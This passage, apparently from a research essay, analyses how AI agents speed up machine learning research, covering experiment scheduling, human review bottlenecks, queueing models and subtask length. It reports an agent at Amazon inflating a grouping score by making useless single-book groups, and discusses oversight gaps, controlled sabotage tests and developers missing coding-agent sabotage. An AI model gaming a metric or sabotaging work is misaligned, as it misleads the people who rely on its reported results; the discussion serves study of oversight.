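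This works only if small trials predict the results of large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees cited training with human feedback, which may not help OpenAI's early models GPT-1 and GPT-2 although it works on the larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. An approach that fails in a small trial may therefore still work in a large one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed an image-recognition model on small sets of images and then moved to a much larger set. The design did well on the small sets but fell short of the best existing models on the larger one, and some of the agent's earlier choices worked poorly on the larger set.

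Zimmer and colleagues therefore forbid their agents to draw conclusions from small runs. An agent first checks for a few seconds that the code doesn't crash, then spends a few minutes on a small subset, and only then runs the full experiment. The short runs are only meant to catch bugs, but that is still useful, since 18 per cent of the trial runs in *Deep Researcher Agent* failed before any real training began. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), agents consult records of past experiments and run a small pilot only when they can't choose an experiment from those records alone.

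Stopping early saves time when the answer is already clear. *Camyla* (2026) describes automatic searches for better ways to outline organs and other structures in medical images. Each search ended as soon as it had confirmed an improvement or used up its budget. Successful searches took 65 chip-hours on average, and unsuccessful ones took 130. The overall average was 88, about a third less than if every search had used 130. Researchers can also stop a single training run that is going badly, although some methods start slowly and overtake the others later.

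Agents have plenty of idle time to think about when to stop an experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments instead of going idle. It often wrote down the numbers it expected and the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment. The ordinary version seemed to need about 1.4 times as much chip time for the same result, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no real difference.

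Parallel search uses more chips to test several ideas at once. Li and colleagues first had an agent improve Meta's search ranking one change at a time, and found that waiting hours for each result limited the number of ideas they could test. Their second system tested about seven changes at once in each round. It completed 1,097 experiments in 31 days. At an average of about four hours each, they would have taken six months in sequence. The resulting model increased the number of searches by 0.23 per cent in a test on real users.

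Each experiment still took just as long, and the seven changes in a round could not build on one another's results. The search also ran out of good ideas: it found its best model well before the end of the month, and the later rounds added nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn point out more generally that extra time and extra chips are not interchangeable, because more time lets a researcher learn from more results in succession, while more chips only allow more experiments per round.

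Some researchers choose to run experiments one at a time. Safdar and Saadeldin restricted their agent this way so that they would know exactly what each change did before the next one built on it. The median run took 2.5 hours, but some took days and the longest took six days, and the agent needed about ten weeks for roughly a hundred experiments. Careful design can avoid some of this waiting. The agent that Zimmer and colleagues set to work on Muon found two separate improvements, of about 3 and 2 per cent, and compared all four combinations of using and not using them to see whether the gains added up. A laboratory with four free chips can run those four experiments at once, but it must first find both improvements.

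### Choosing better experiments

Better judgement reduces the number of rounds, and Jaffe and Sherburn have measured by how much. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or improving a small language model. The model under test only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI model wrote the code. The tested model could run one experiment at a time on a single chip, with 40 hours of chip time in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each.

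The experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. If that carried over to the example project, the 160 hours of experiments in its twenty rounds would shrink to about 70 for the same result. It may not carry over fully, because the problems were small and came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the measure fell by about half for the two models they tested, though with so few problems, chance may have affected the result.

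Research split into short tasks can use only part of this advantage. A person can give a model the short task of ranking ten possible experiments, then choose among them. But the models in the test chose one experiment after another for up to 120 hours and adjusted their plans to the results. In this scheme, people do that orchestration.

### Predicted results

Researchers may not need to run an experiment if a model can predict its outcome. Tom Cunningham, a player in METR's exercise, imagined reports that already contain an agent's best guess at the results of a test or survey. A researcher could use these guesses to improve the plan and run only the final version.

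Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, studied this question using eight past machine learning competitions. AI models proposed 288 changes to existing programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82 per cent of the changes. It was much less accurate about the size of the change, and its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the outcomes. All five models underestimated large changes. When the true improvement was 2 units on the study's common scale, the best model predicted about 1.2.

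Bansal and colleagues conclude that researchers can use such predictions to decide which ideas to try first, but that the predictions cannot yet replace the experiments. Under a simple statistical model, on average, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest yields about 70 per cent of the gain from the actual best idea, while a random choice yields none.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar result with 1,173 experiments from their own study. The models had access to the earlier results of the same project, and they predicted scores clearly better than a rule that repeats the last score. The best models had closed about half the gap between that rule's accuracy and the highest accuracy that random variation between repeated runs allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by about 2030.

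One compromise is to trust only confident predictions. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a machine learning program will print, including error messages and scores, and to estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. Their agent ran a program only when that estimate was low. It did up to 22 per cent better on average than an agent without predictions, and ran fewer programs.

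### Speculative experiments

A laboratory can also keep running every experiment but start some early, before anybody knows whether the project will need them. Kwa expects researchers to run these speculative experiments when waiting becomes their main problem.

Suppose the researcher in the example project starts two experiments together, the one the plan calls for and a guess at the follow-up. Both take 8 hours. If the guess turns out to be right, the project has finished the experiments of two rounds in 8 hours. If it is wrong, the researcher has to run the correct follow-up, and the two rounds need 16 hours. When the guess is right half the time, the average is 12 hours for two rounds, so the run time per round falls from 8 hours to 6. In general, if the guess is right with probability $p$, the average is

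$$\frac{8 + (1-p)\times 8}{2} = 8 - 4p \ \text{ hours per round}$$

Wrong guesses waste runs. Two rounds normally need two experiments, but each wrong guess adds a third, so the average is 2.5 and the project uses 25 per cent more chip time than it would without guessing. If the researcher adds a new guess every time an experiment starts, instead of in every other round, the run time falls further, to about 5.3 hours, but the extra chip time rises to a third.

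With 6 hours of run time and agents ten times as fast, speculation shortens the round from 12.3 to 10.3 hours and raises the speedup from 1.95 to 2.33. Without speculation, even instant coding and analysis would give a smaller speedup. These figures apply if the guessed experiment is ready when the first one starts. If the researcher instead plans it while the first experiment is running, it starts about three hours later, but a correct guess also saves planning and coding time, and the average round takes about 10 hours.

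The gain depends on how well someone can guess the result. If the next step depended only on whether the score went up or down, the 82 per cent accuracy that Bansal and colleagues measured would reduce the run time to about 4.7 hours. But in the sparse attention project it also matters why the score went down, since a bug and a bad idea call for different experiments. A laboratory could run all of three possible follow-ups, which would reduce the run time to 4 hours per round but double the number of runs. To cover three possibilities at each of the next two steps, it would need 12 speculative experiments (3 + 9), only two of which would be useful.

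Guessing the first experiment's result does not help when the follow-up needs the trained model that experiment produces, as in the training stages that Zhou and colleagues recorded. Guessing is also least reliable when a result is surprising, and surprising results are often the ones that change a project's direction. The agent whose model kept repeating itself, for example, had no reason to prepare an experiment on that problem in advance.

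Speculation also needs spare chips. In a laboratory with a long queue, a quarter more runs makes everyone wait longer, which can cancel the time saved. A few wasted runs of 8 hours on a handful of chips may be acceptable, but few laboratories would risk a six-day run on a guess. When research is split into short tasks, a person has to specify the guessed experiment, so every wrong guess wastes 2 hours of human planning as well as the chip time.

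## People who plan and review the tasks

Each round of tasks takes hours of human work, which more chips or faster agents don't supply. People who orchestrate the work themselves have to choose a question, write the specification, check the output, merge it with the rest of the project and decide what to do next. A finished subtask produces a script, a chart or a score, but each of these jobs also requires something that isn't in the output.

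### What the output leaves out

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes these jobs in detail. It covers twelve weeks at Amazon in which AI agents ran more than 220 experiments to improve the company's book recommendations. The agents picked the individual experiments, so they had more freedom than agents in research split into short tasks. People designed the evaluations, wrote the instructions for each series of experiments and made most of the larger changes of direction.

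Choosing a question requires a view of what is worth knowing, which depends on the laboratory's goals and its other projects. The scores in the sparse attention project show which variant did best, but not whether attention is still the best place to save computing power. Anthropic calls this judgement research taste and still sees a large gap between its models and people in it, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. AI can make some of these choices, however. In one of Amazon's two systems, a second AI agent stepped in when progress stalled and advised the first to change the recommendation model's inputs. Over the next three experiments, the share of cases in which the customer's next purchase was among six suggested books rose from 5.5 to 6.0 per cent. In the other system, people chose the new directions. One of their choices coincided with a drop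 in the main score, and the next produced the best result of the campaign.

A specification has to define success, including conditions that its author may not have thought of. The second Amazon system sorted millions of books into nested groups, and its main score measured how similar the books within a group were. An agent found that it could raise the score by making more, smaller groups, until the deepest ones held a single book each and were useless for browsing. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. They could not have learned from the agent's report of a higher score that these changes were needed.

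A reviewer checking an output needs a standard that does not come from the agent and some knowledge of how the work was done. In one series of 30 experiments at Amazon, 11 in a row failed because the scoring program could not process the larger output within its ten-minute limit. The agent kept going until a person intervened.

Merging requires knowledge of the other subtasks. If one agent replaces the attention layer in a file while another changes how that file loads documents, each change may pass its own tests and still break the other. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most put considerable effort into dividing the work so that the agents would not conflict.

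Deciding what to do next requires knowing the project's whole history and considering options outside the current task. After more than 150 experiments, no version of Amazon's grouping system had met all three usability criteria at once. The agents could only have kept adjusting the model, but a researcher concluded that the criteria conflicted and solved the problem with a processing step outside the model.

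### One person as a service point

If one person spends a total of 15 minutes specifying and reviewing each subtask, that person can handle at most four subtasks an hour, however many agents the laboratory runs.

How many agents it takes to reach this ceiling depends on how long they can work alone. Roboticists studied the same problem twenty years ago. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that word for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of drone operators, give the usual formula:

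$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a machine can work alone}}{\text{time a person must spend on it}} + 1$$

If an agent works for an hour on each subtask, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or 5, so five agents fill the person's time. If the agent needs only six minutes, the fan-out is 6/15 + 1, or 1.4, so one person cannot keep even two agents busy. Making agents ten times as fast therefore reduces the number that a person can supervise, and the person can still handle at most four subtasks an hour.

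The formula assumes that the agents take turns neatly. In practice some subtasks finish together and others leave the person with nothing to do. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes what happens then. In its simplest model, jobs arrive at random and the time each one needs varies randomly around an average $s$. If the load $\rho$ is the share of time for which the person is busy, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

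$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

With 15 minutes per subtask, this gives:

| Load | Subtasks per hour | Average time until the person has dealt with a subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 30 minutes |
| 70% | 2.8 | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 | 75 minutes |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 3.8 | 5 hours |

At 90 per cent load, a subtask spends ten times its service time in the system, because a busy person has little spare time to catch up. If three extra subtasks arrive together, they add 45 minutes of work. A person at half load has 30 spare minutes in every hour and clears the backlog in an hour and a half. At 90 per cent load, the person has only 6 spare minutes an hour, so the same backlog lasts seven and a half hours, and another group of subtasks will probably arrive before then.

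More regular work shortens the wait. If every subtask took exactly 15 minutes, the average at 90 per cent load would be 82 minutes instead of 150. This is one argument for giving subtasks a standard form. Two people sharing one list and handling twice as many subtasks between them would also reduce the average from 150 minutes, to about 79, but both would have to understand all of the work.

With a fixed group of agents, the review queue cannot grow without limit, because agents sit idle while they wait for review and produce nothing new. If run times and review times vary as randomly as in the simple model, five agents with one-hour subtasks complete 3.2 subtasks an hour instead of four. Eight agents complete 3.9, but after each subtask an agent then waits more than an hour for its work to be reviewed and its next specification to arrive.

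The example project has the same structure on a larger scale. The hour of judgement at the end of one round is followed directly by the two hours of planning for the next, so each round needs one three-hour block of human work and then runs unattended for 9.3 hours. The fan-out is 9.3/3 + 1, or 4.1. One researcher could therefore just about run four such projects if no two ever needed attention at the same time. With random overlaps, projects would sometimes have to wait for the researcher, so the average round would last about 15.3 hours instead of 12.3, and the speedup of each project would fall from 1.95 to 1.57. The researcher would still complete 3.2 times as many rounds as with a single project.

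### How many agents people can supervise

In practice, supervisors seem to stay at the low end of these figures. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people, eight of whom usually ran three agents at once. Most ran between two and four, though one had given small, isolated problems to 20 sessions.

The attention each machine needs also rises with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divided it into four parts: looking over all the robots to see which needs help, recalling what that one was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. In a simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, one operator supervised four drones. When they included the time that drones spent waiting for the operator, their model's estimate of how many drones one person could control fell by as much as 67 per cent, mainly because operators did not notice that a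 drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that called for help only in exceptional cases, the estimate fell by 36 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each subtask takes 15 minutes of a person's time, that would mean a practical limit of 2.8 subtasks an hour. Delays do less harm in research than in flying, since a finished script can sit unread for an hour, but a busy researcher may skim it.

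Better tools can make it easier to keep track of work in progress, which is only a small part of what a reviewer does. Long and colleagues built a display that shows which tasks depend on which, and which agents are waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers used it for short programming jobs and completed 63 per cent more of them per minute than with their usual tools. At peak, they had an average of 3.25 agents running instead of 2.31. But they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents, or more successful at redirecting them, and nobody in the experiment had to review or merge code.

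### Liang's novelty bottleneck

If people become better at specifying work and agents need less correction, the 15 minutes will shrink. Liang's model, which the discussion of parallel projects has already touched on, concerns what happens to human effort as the work itself grows. It treats a task as a series of $E$ small decisions. Some share of them, $\nu$, is novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also check the output, correct errors and split the task into pieces, at costs of $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ per decision. Total human effort is

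$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

Liang calls this proportionality "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent, and each costs a fixed amount to specify.
- A constant share of decisions needs a person.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the size of the output.
- People know what they want before the work starts.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

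The result depends mostly on the assumptions of fixed cost and constant share. Under these assumptions, the effort of specifying a task grows in proportion to its size, even if checking takes no effort. Liang points out that a person can use a perfect check to find out whether an answer is right, but the agent can't learn from it which answer the person wanted.

The model assumes that the agent does not learn from the answers it gets, which keeps the share of novel decisions constant. If the agent did learn from each answer, and the share fell in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, a task of 1,000 decisions would need a person for only seven or eight, and one of 10,000 for about ten. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but in early 2026 knew of no system that learned this way.

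The problem is worse when people don't already know what they want, because they have to keep reacting to what they see. This is often the case in research. For example, the researcher in the sparse attention project may decide how much loss of quality on long documents is acceptable only after seeing which kinds of document are affected.

Liang's simulations calculate the human effort spent on specification, checking and correction, but leave out the cost of splitting the task. In one simulation, 30 per cent of decisions are novel. With an agent that gets 95 per cent of routine decisions and 30 per cent of novel ones right, human effort comes to 0.84 units per decision. With an agent that gets 99 and 70 per cent right and catches four fifths of its own mistakes, effort falls to 0.36 units, of which 0.30 is specification. Specification would still take 0.30 units if the agent were flawless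 and nobody checked its work, so improving the agent can reduce human effort by a factor of 2.8 at most. This limit has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the share of novel decisions in place of the serial fraction. However, these results only follow from the simulation's assumptions, and the 30 per cent was not measured on any real task.

Liang also derives a stronger claim, that human effort is either proportional to the task or constant, with nothing in between, and calls it the prediction most likely to be wrong. The speed of research depends less on this distinction than on how much attention each subtask takes. If each subtask took 1.5 minutes of attention instead of 15, effort would still be proportional to the work, but one person could handle forty subtasks an hour.

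The more reliable an agent is, the less often a person has to check its work. If the person wants an 80 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong since the last check, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has to be checked every 4 steps. At 99 per cent, the interval is 22 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is 223. The number of checks still grows with the length of the project, but the least reliable of these agents needs about fifty times as many as the most reliable. Greater reliability does not reduce the work of specifying tasks in the same way, unless the agent also gets better at guessing what the person wants.

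### How much checking finds

How much people can reduce their checking depends on what their checks find. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this for code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects that scores solutions by running tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and about nine in ten had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

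METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed. Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others solved it but were badly written. To check the reviewers' consistency, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR adjusted its estimate of one half for this strictness, but the result also shows that human review is inconsistent, since two competent maintainers often disagree.

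METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a first review. The models are also old. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic staff rated their model's code as somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by the time of the report. The share of work that needs redoing is probably lower for the models of late 2026, but it directly affects the queue. If a person sends back half of all subtasks, and each new attempt takes another 15 minutes of that person's time, the average subtask needs two passes and the ceiling falls from four accepted subtasks an hour to two. If the person sends back one in five, the ceiling is 3.2.

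### Oversight demand and capacity

Chan and colleagues say that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. In their terms, oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people carry out. A company with enough capacity can therefore still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

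Automation changes both the demand for human planning and review and the capacity to provide it. Demand rises when agents produce more code and run more experiments per hour, when they make more errors than people would, and when faster progress gives each decision larger consequences. Demand falls as agents become more reliable. Capacity grows if researchers who no longer write code spend that time on review. It also grows because agents leave fuller records of their work than people do. Capacity shrinks if the company employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. One of Owen's interviewees worried about losing this knowledge by not writing the code oneself.

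In the queue, demand is the hours of review that arrive, and capacity is the hours that people have for it. The queue leaves out skipped reviews, which many organisations seem to choose when the line gets long. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 per cent of 239 surveyed developers reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals only reflect faults that somebody noticed, and a wrong conclusion from an experiment can go unnoticed for much longer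 than a broken website.

Chan and colleagues propose ways for AI companies to measure their own gap. Software could record how researchers divide their time between research and reviewing agents' output. Companies could count the defects in AI-made code and analyses at each level of human review. They could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and record how often reviewers and monitoring tools catch the sabotage. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 94 per cent of more than 100 developers missed sabotage by a coding agent, mostly because they had barely reviewed its code.

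### Faster review and what it costs

Faster review can remove only part of the human time. Suppose 5 of the 15 minutes go to the specification and 10 to the review. With instant review, one person could handle 12 subtasks an hour instead of four. In the example project, planning takes twice as long as judging results. If judging took no time, the round would shrink from 12.3 to 11.3 hours and the speedup would rise only from 1.95 to 2.12.

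The easiest way to save review time is to check a random sample. A person who reviews one subtask in five spends an average of 7 minutes per subtask and can handle eight or nine an hour. But later steps in research build on earlier ones. If each of ten dependent subtasks has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault, all ten are sound only 60 per cent of the time. A flawless review of every fifth subtask raises that to just 66 per cent, and would probably miss a single act of sabotage. Sampling is better for measuring quality, which is how Chan and colleagues would use it. If a reviewer finds no fault in 50 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate of faults is probably below 6 per cent, and the laboratory can use that estimate to decide how much review that kind of work needs.

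Automatic tests can cover every subtask and need no human attention once they are written. Writing them moves effort from review to specification, which is most worthwhile when many subtasks share the same tests. METR's maintainers found that passing code can still have a lot wrong with it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a test written for one particular change may also reject a correct solution that works differently. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it examined, but people had already screened that benchmark for bad tests, which nobody has done for the tests of a new research idea.

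A machine-checked proof goes further than tests because it covers every case its statement describes, not just the few that somebody thought to test. Liang lists formal verification among the methods that could keep the effort of checking from growing with the size of the output. In the sparse attention project, a proof could establish that a fast version of the new layer computes the same function as a slow and simple one. A person would only have to read the statement, though a careless statement can be true without covering what matters. Proofs hardly help with judging results, however, since only an experiment can show that the variant does better on long documents.

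AI reviewers can read anything, including analyses and reports. Reviewing one change is also a short task, so it suits research split into short tasks and needs no long-horizon training. Anthropic introduced an AI code review system after the amount of code per engineer tripled in a year and human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes several agents that look for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings. The share of the company's code changes that received substantial comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and a person still has to approve the change.

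An AI reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many bugs. The Next Web reports that Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website and found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a gain, but it would be risky to replace people with the AI reviewer on that evidence. At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite each training program before it ran. On its first use, the agent corrected 14 faults, one of which would have wasted more than ten hours on eight chips. These were mistakes in how the program ran, and it was the researchers who noticed that the score itself was misleading.

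Making review easier also attracts more work. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), software projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer received about 8 per cent more changes from people and 5 per cent more from automated accounts. That increase is enough to cancel a small reduction in the work of reviewing each change. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier than other developers did to keep up with the volume and pace of changes.

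## How the length of each task changes the total

The speedup of 1.95 in the example project assumes that agents do each round's 13 hours of coding and analysis without human involvement. Suppose instead that the laboratory splits this work into 13 subtasks, each of which would take a person one hour. An agent finishes each subtask in six minutes, but a person needs 15 minutes to specify and review it. The specifying and reviewing add 3.25 hours to each round, so it lasts 15.55 hours instead of 12.3, and the speedup falls to 24/15.55, or 1.54. If the agents finished their subtasks instantly, the speedup would still be only 1.68.

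| Length of each subtask | Handoffs per round | Handoff time (hours) | Length of a round (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 52 | 13 | 25.3 | 0.95 |
| 30 minutes | 26 | 6.5 | 18.8 | 1.28 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 3.25 | 15.55 | 1.54 |
| 3 hours 15 minutes | 4 | 1 | 13.3 | 1.80 |
| 13 hours | 1 | 0.25 | 12.55 | 1.91 |

With 15-minute subtasks, the project is slower than without AI, because each handoff takes as long as a person would have needed to do the subtask. One-hour subtasks more than double the human work per round, from 3 hours to 6.25, so one researcher could run about two projects at once instead of four.

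The researcher can save some time by writing the next specification while the agent works. If the specification takes 5 of the 15 minutes, doing this for 12 of the 13 subtasks saves an hour and raises the speedup to 1.65. This only works when the next specification doesn't depend on the result the agent is still producing.

### The best length for a subtask

Longer subtasks need fewer handoffs, but each one puts more work at risk. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 8 hours of work on average, a one-hour subtask has a 12 per cent chance of containing at least one. For an eight-hour subtask the chance is 63 per cent, and the reviewer has eight times as much work to check and perhaps throw away.

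A simple model puts the two costs together. Let $L$ be the length of a subtask, $h$ the handoff cost and $H$ the average amount of work between mistakes, all in hours. Handoffs cost $h/L$ per hour of work. Mistakes come once every $H$ hours, on average halfway through a subtask, so each one spoils $L/2$ hours of work. The total cost per hour of work is

$$\frac{h}{L} + \frac{L}{2H}$$

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

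$$L = \sqrt{2hH}$$

With 15-minute handoffs and a mistake every 8 hours, the best task length is 2 hours, and handoffs and spoiled work add 25 per cent to the working time. If mistakes come every 200 hours instead, the best length is 10 hours, and handoffs and spoiled work add 5 per cent.

The formula has the same form as a rule that *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derived for long computer jobs. Operators saved a job's state at intervals so that they would not have to start over after a crash. Saving more often took more time but left less work to repeat. At one site that Young knew, saving took 15 seconds and failures came every 14.7 hours on average, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. The lowest possible overhead is $\sqrt{2h/H}$, a result that *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) gives for supercomputers.

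For research, the model is only illustrative, and the values of $h$ and $H$ are made up. It rests on these assumptions:

- A handoff takes the same time whatever the length of the subtask.
- Mistakes come at random and at a constant rate, and are rare within one subtask.
- The work done before a mistake is still usable.
- An hour of repeated work costs as much as an hour of a person's time.
- The review catches every mistake.
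- The next agent learns everything it needs from the handoff.

Changing the first four shifts the best length but doesn't remove the trade-off. If review time grows in proportion to the output, that part of the handoff takes the same time per hour of work at any task length, so only the fixed part affects the best length. With a fixed part of 5 minutes, the best lengths fall to 1.2 and 5.8 hours. They fall further if review time grows faster than the output, as it may when the decisions in a long piece of work depend on one another.

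Young assumed that operators notice a failure about when it happens. A reviewer sees an agent's mistake only at the end of a subtask, and may have to discard the whole subtask. The second term of the formula then doubles, and the best lengths fall to 1.4 and 7.1 hours. If agents are ten times as fast as people, however, repeating work takes a tenth of the time, which makes the best length about three times as long.

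Mistakes that slip through review are harder to handle. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied computer errors that are detected only after a delay. They proved that the delay doesn't change the best interval between saves, because it adds the same amount of lost time to every error. But this holds only if someone can trace the error back and return to a state saved before it. When a computer keeps only its last few saved states, an error detected late can force the whole job to start again. A research project might also have to start again if a faulty data filter from the second round is discovered in the twelfth, after ten rounds of decisions based on it.

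### A fixed limit costs more as agents improve

In the model, the best subtask length grows with the square root of $H$, so an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes should get subtasks twice as long. A laboratory that limits subtasks to one hour for safety reasons can't make this adjustment, and its overhead per hour of work never falls below $h/L$, or 25 per cent.

| Average work between mistakes | Extra cost with a one-hour limit | Extra cost at the best length |
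|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 31% | 25% (2 hours) |
| 50 hours | 26% | 10% (5 hours) |
| 200 hours | 25% | 5% (10 hours) |

The limit causes a loss of 6 percentage points with the less reliable agent and 20 with the most reliable one, because nearly all of the benefit of greater reliability would have come from longer subtasks. In the example project, ten-hour subtasks would give a speedup of about 1.9 instead of 1.54. A competitor without the limit would gain this advantage as agents improved, even if both laboratories used the same agents.

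METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of the current value of $H$. If mistakes came at a constant rate, $H$ would equal a model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) divided by 0.69. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With a 16-hour horizon, $H$ would be about 23 hours and the best task length would be 3.4 hours, so a one-hour limit would already be too short.

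The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, however. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation in its success therefore came from differences between the tasks. If the agent cannot do one step of a task, splitting the task does not make that step easier, though it lets the reviewer find the problem sooner. A laboratory loses little by making subtasks long if they are of a kind the agent always completes.

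### Lost context

The model's last assumption is that no information is lost between subtasks. In practice, an agent learns things in one subtask that the next one needs but nobody thinks to pass on. In the sparse attention project, an agent that repairs a crashing script might notice that the script cuts off the ends of very long documents. The specification only mentioned the crash, so the agent fixes only that, and the tests pass. Two subtasks later, another agent has to explain why the variant does badly on long documents without knowing that the script cuts off their ends.

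The research organisation Ought tested an extreme form of this with people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles in autumn 2018. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the puzzle. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

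The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress on their puzzle, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a job that the next player could do without understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for later players.

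The experiment doesn't show how much slower the relay was. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, the players had no practice in splitting up problems, and 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so those chains may have ended too soon. Goldhaber said afterwards that the experiment settled little about whether people can solve hard problems this way in general.

With better preparation, short tasks can work well. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in teams of seven on tasks that typically take less than 15 minutes, each with a description of everything the developer needed to know about one function. A team worked 5.76 times as fast as a single developer, and reviewers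 found no significant difference in code quality. Each team member got less done per hour than a developer working alone, by a factor of 1.3, but new developers on the teams made their first contribution after 44 minutes, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone.

Aghayi and LaToza did not count the effort of designing the program to split into such tasks. In decomposed research, that effort is part of the orchestration, and the researcher has to repeat some of it whenever a result changes the plan. Somebody can also settle the design of an online shop before the programmers start, which is rarely possible for an experiment.

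Lost context also helps to explain why AI systems that can do hour-long tasks don't take over every hour-long piece of a job. Epoch AI discussed this in a 2025 essay, when the best systems had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and the systems wrote them well, yet people still wrote their own. The hard part was getting information from outside the task. To answer an email about a possible job, for example, a system would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what was said.

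In the essay, Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that a system able to do every one-second task could do every job, even though any job consists of one-second actions. Its reasons are that when work is split so finely, each piece depends on a great deal of context, and it is hard to tell which piece caused a good or bad result.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons. Time horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, so an hour in software may correspond to minutes elsewhere. They are also shorter when people need reliable results. The one-hour horizon at 50 per cent success was about 15 minutes at 80 per cent and, by a naive extrapolation, less than a minute at 99 per cent. Horizons have since become much longer, but by the same extrapolation, a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would be only about ten minutes at 99 per cent. The ten-minute figure is very uncertain because METR does not report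 a 99 per cent horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure.

METR's definition of a long task already reflects the need for context. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that "only make sense ...".

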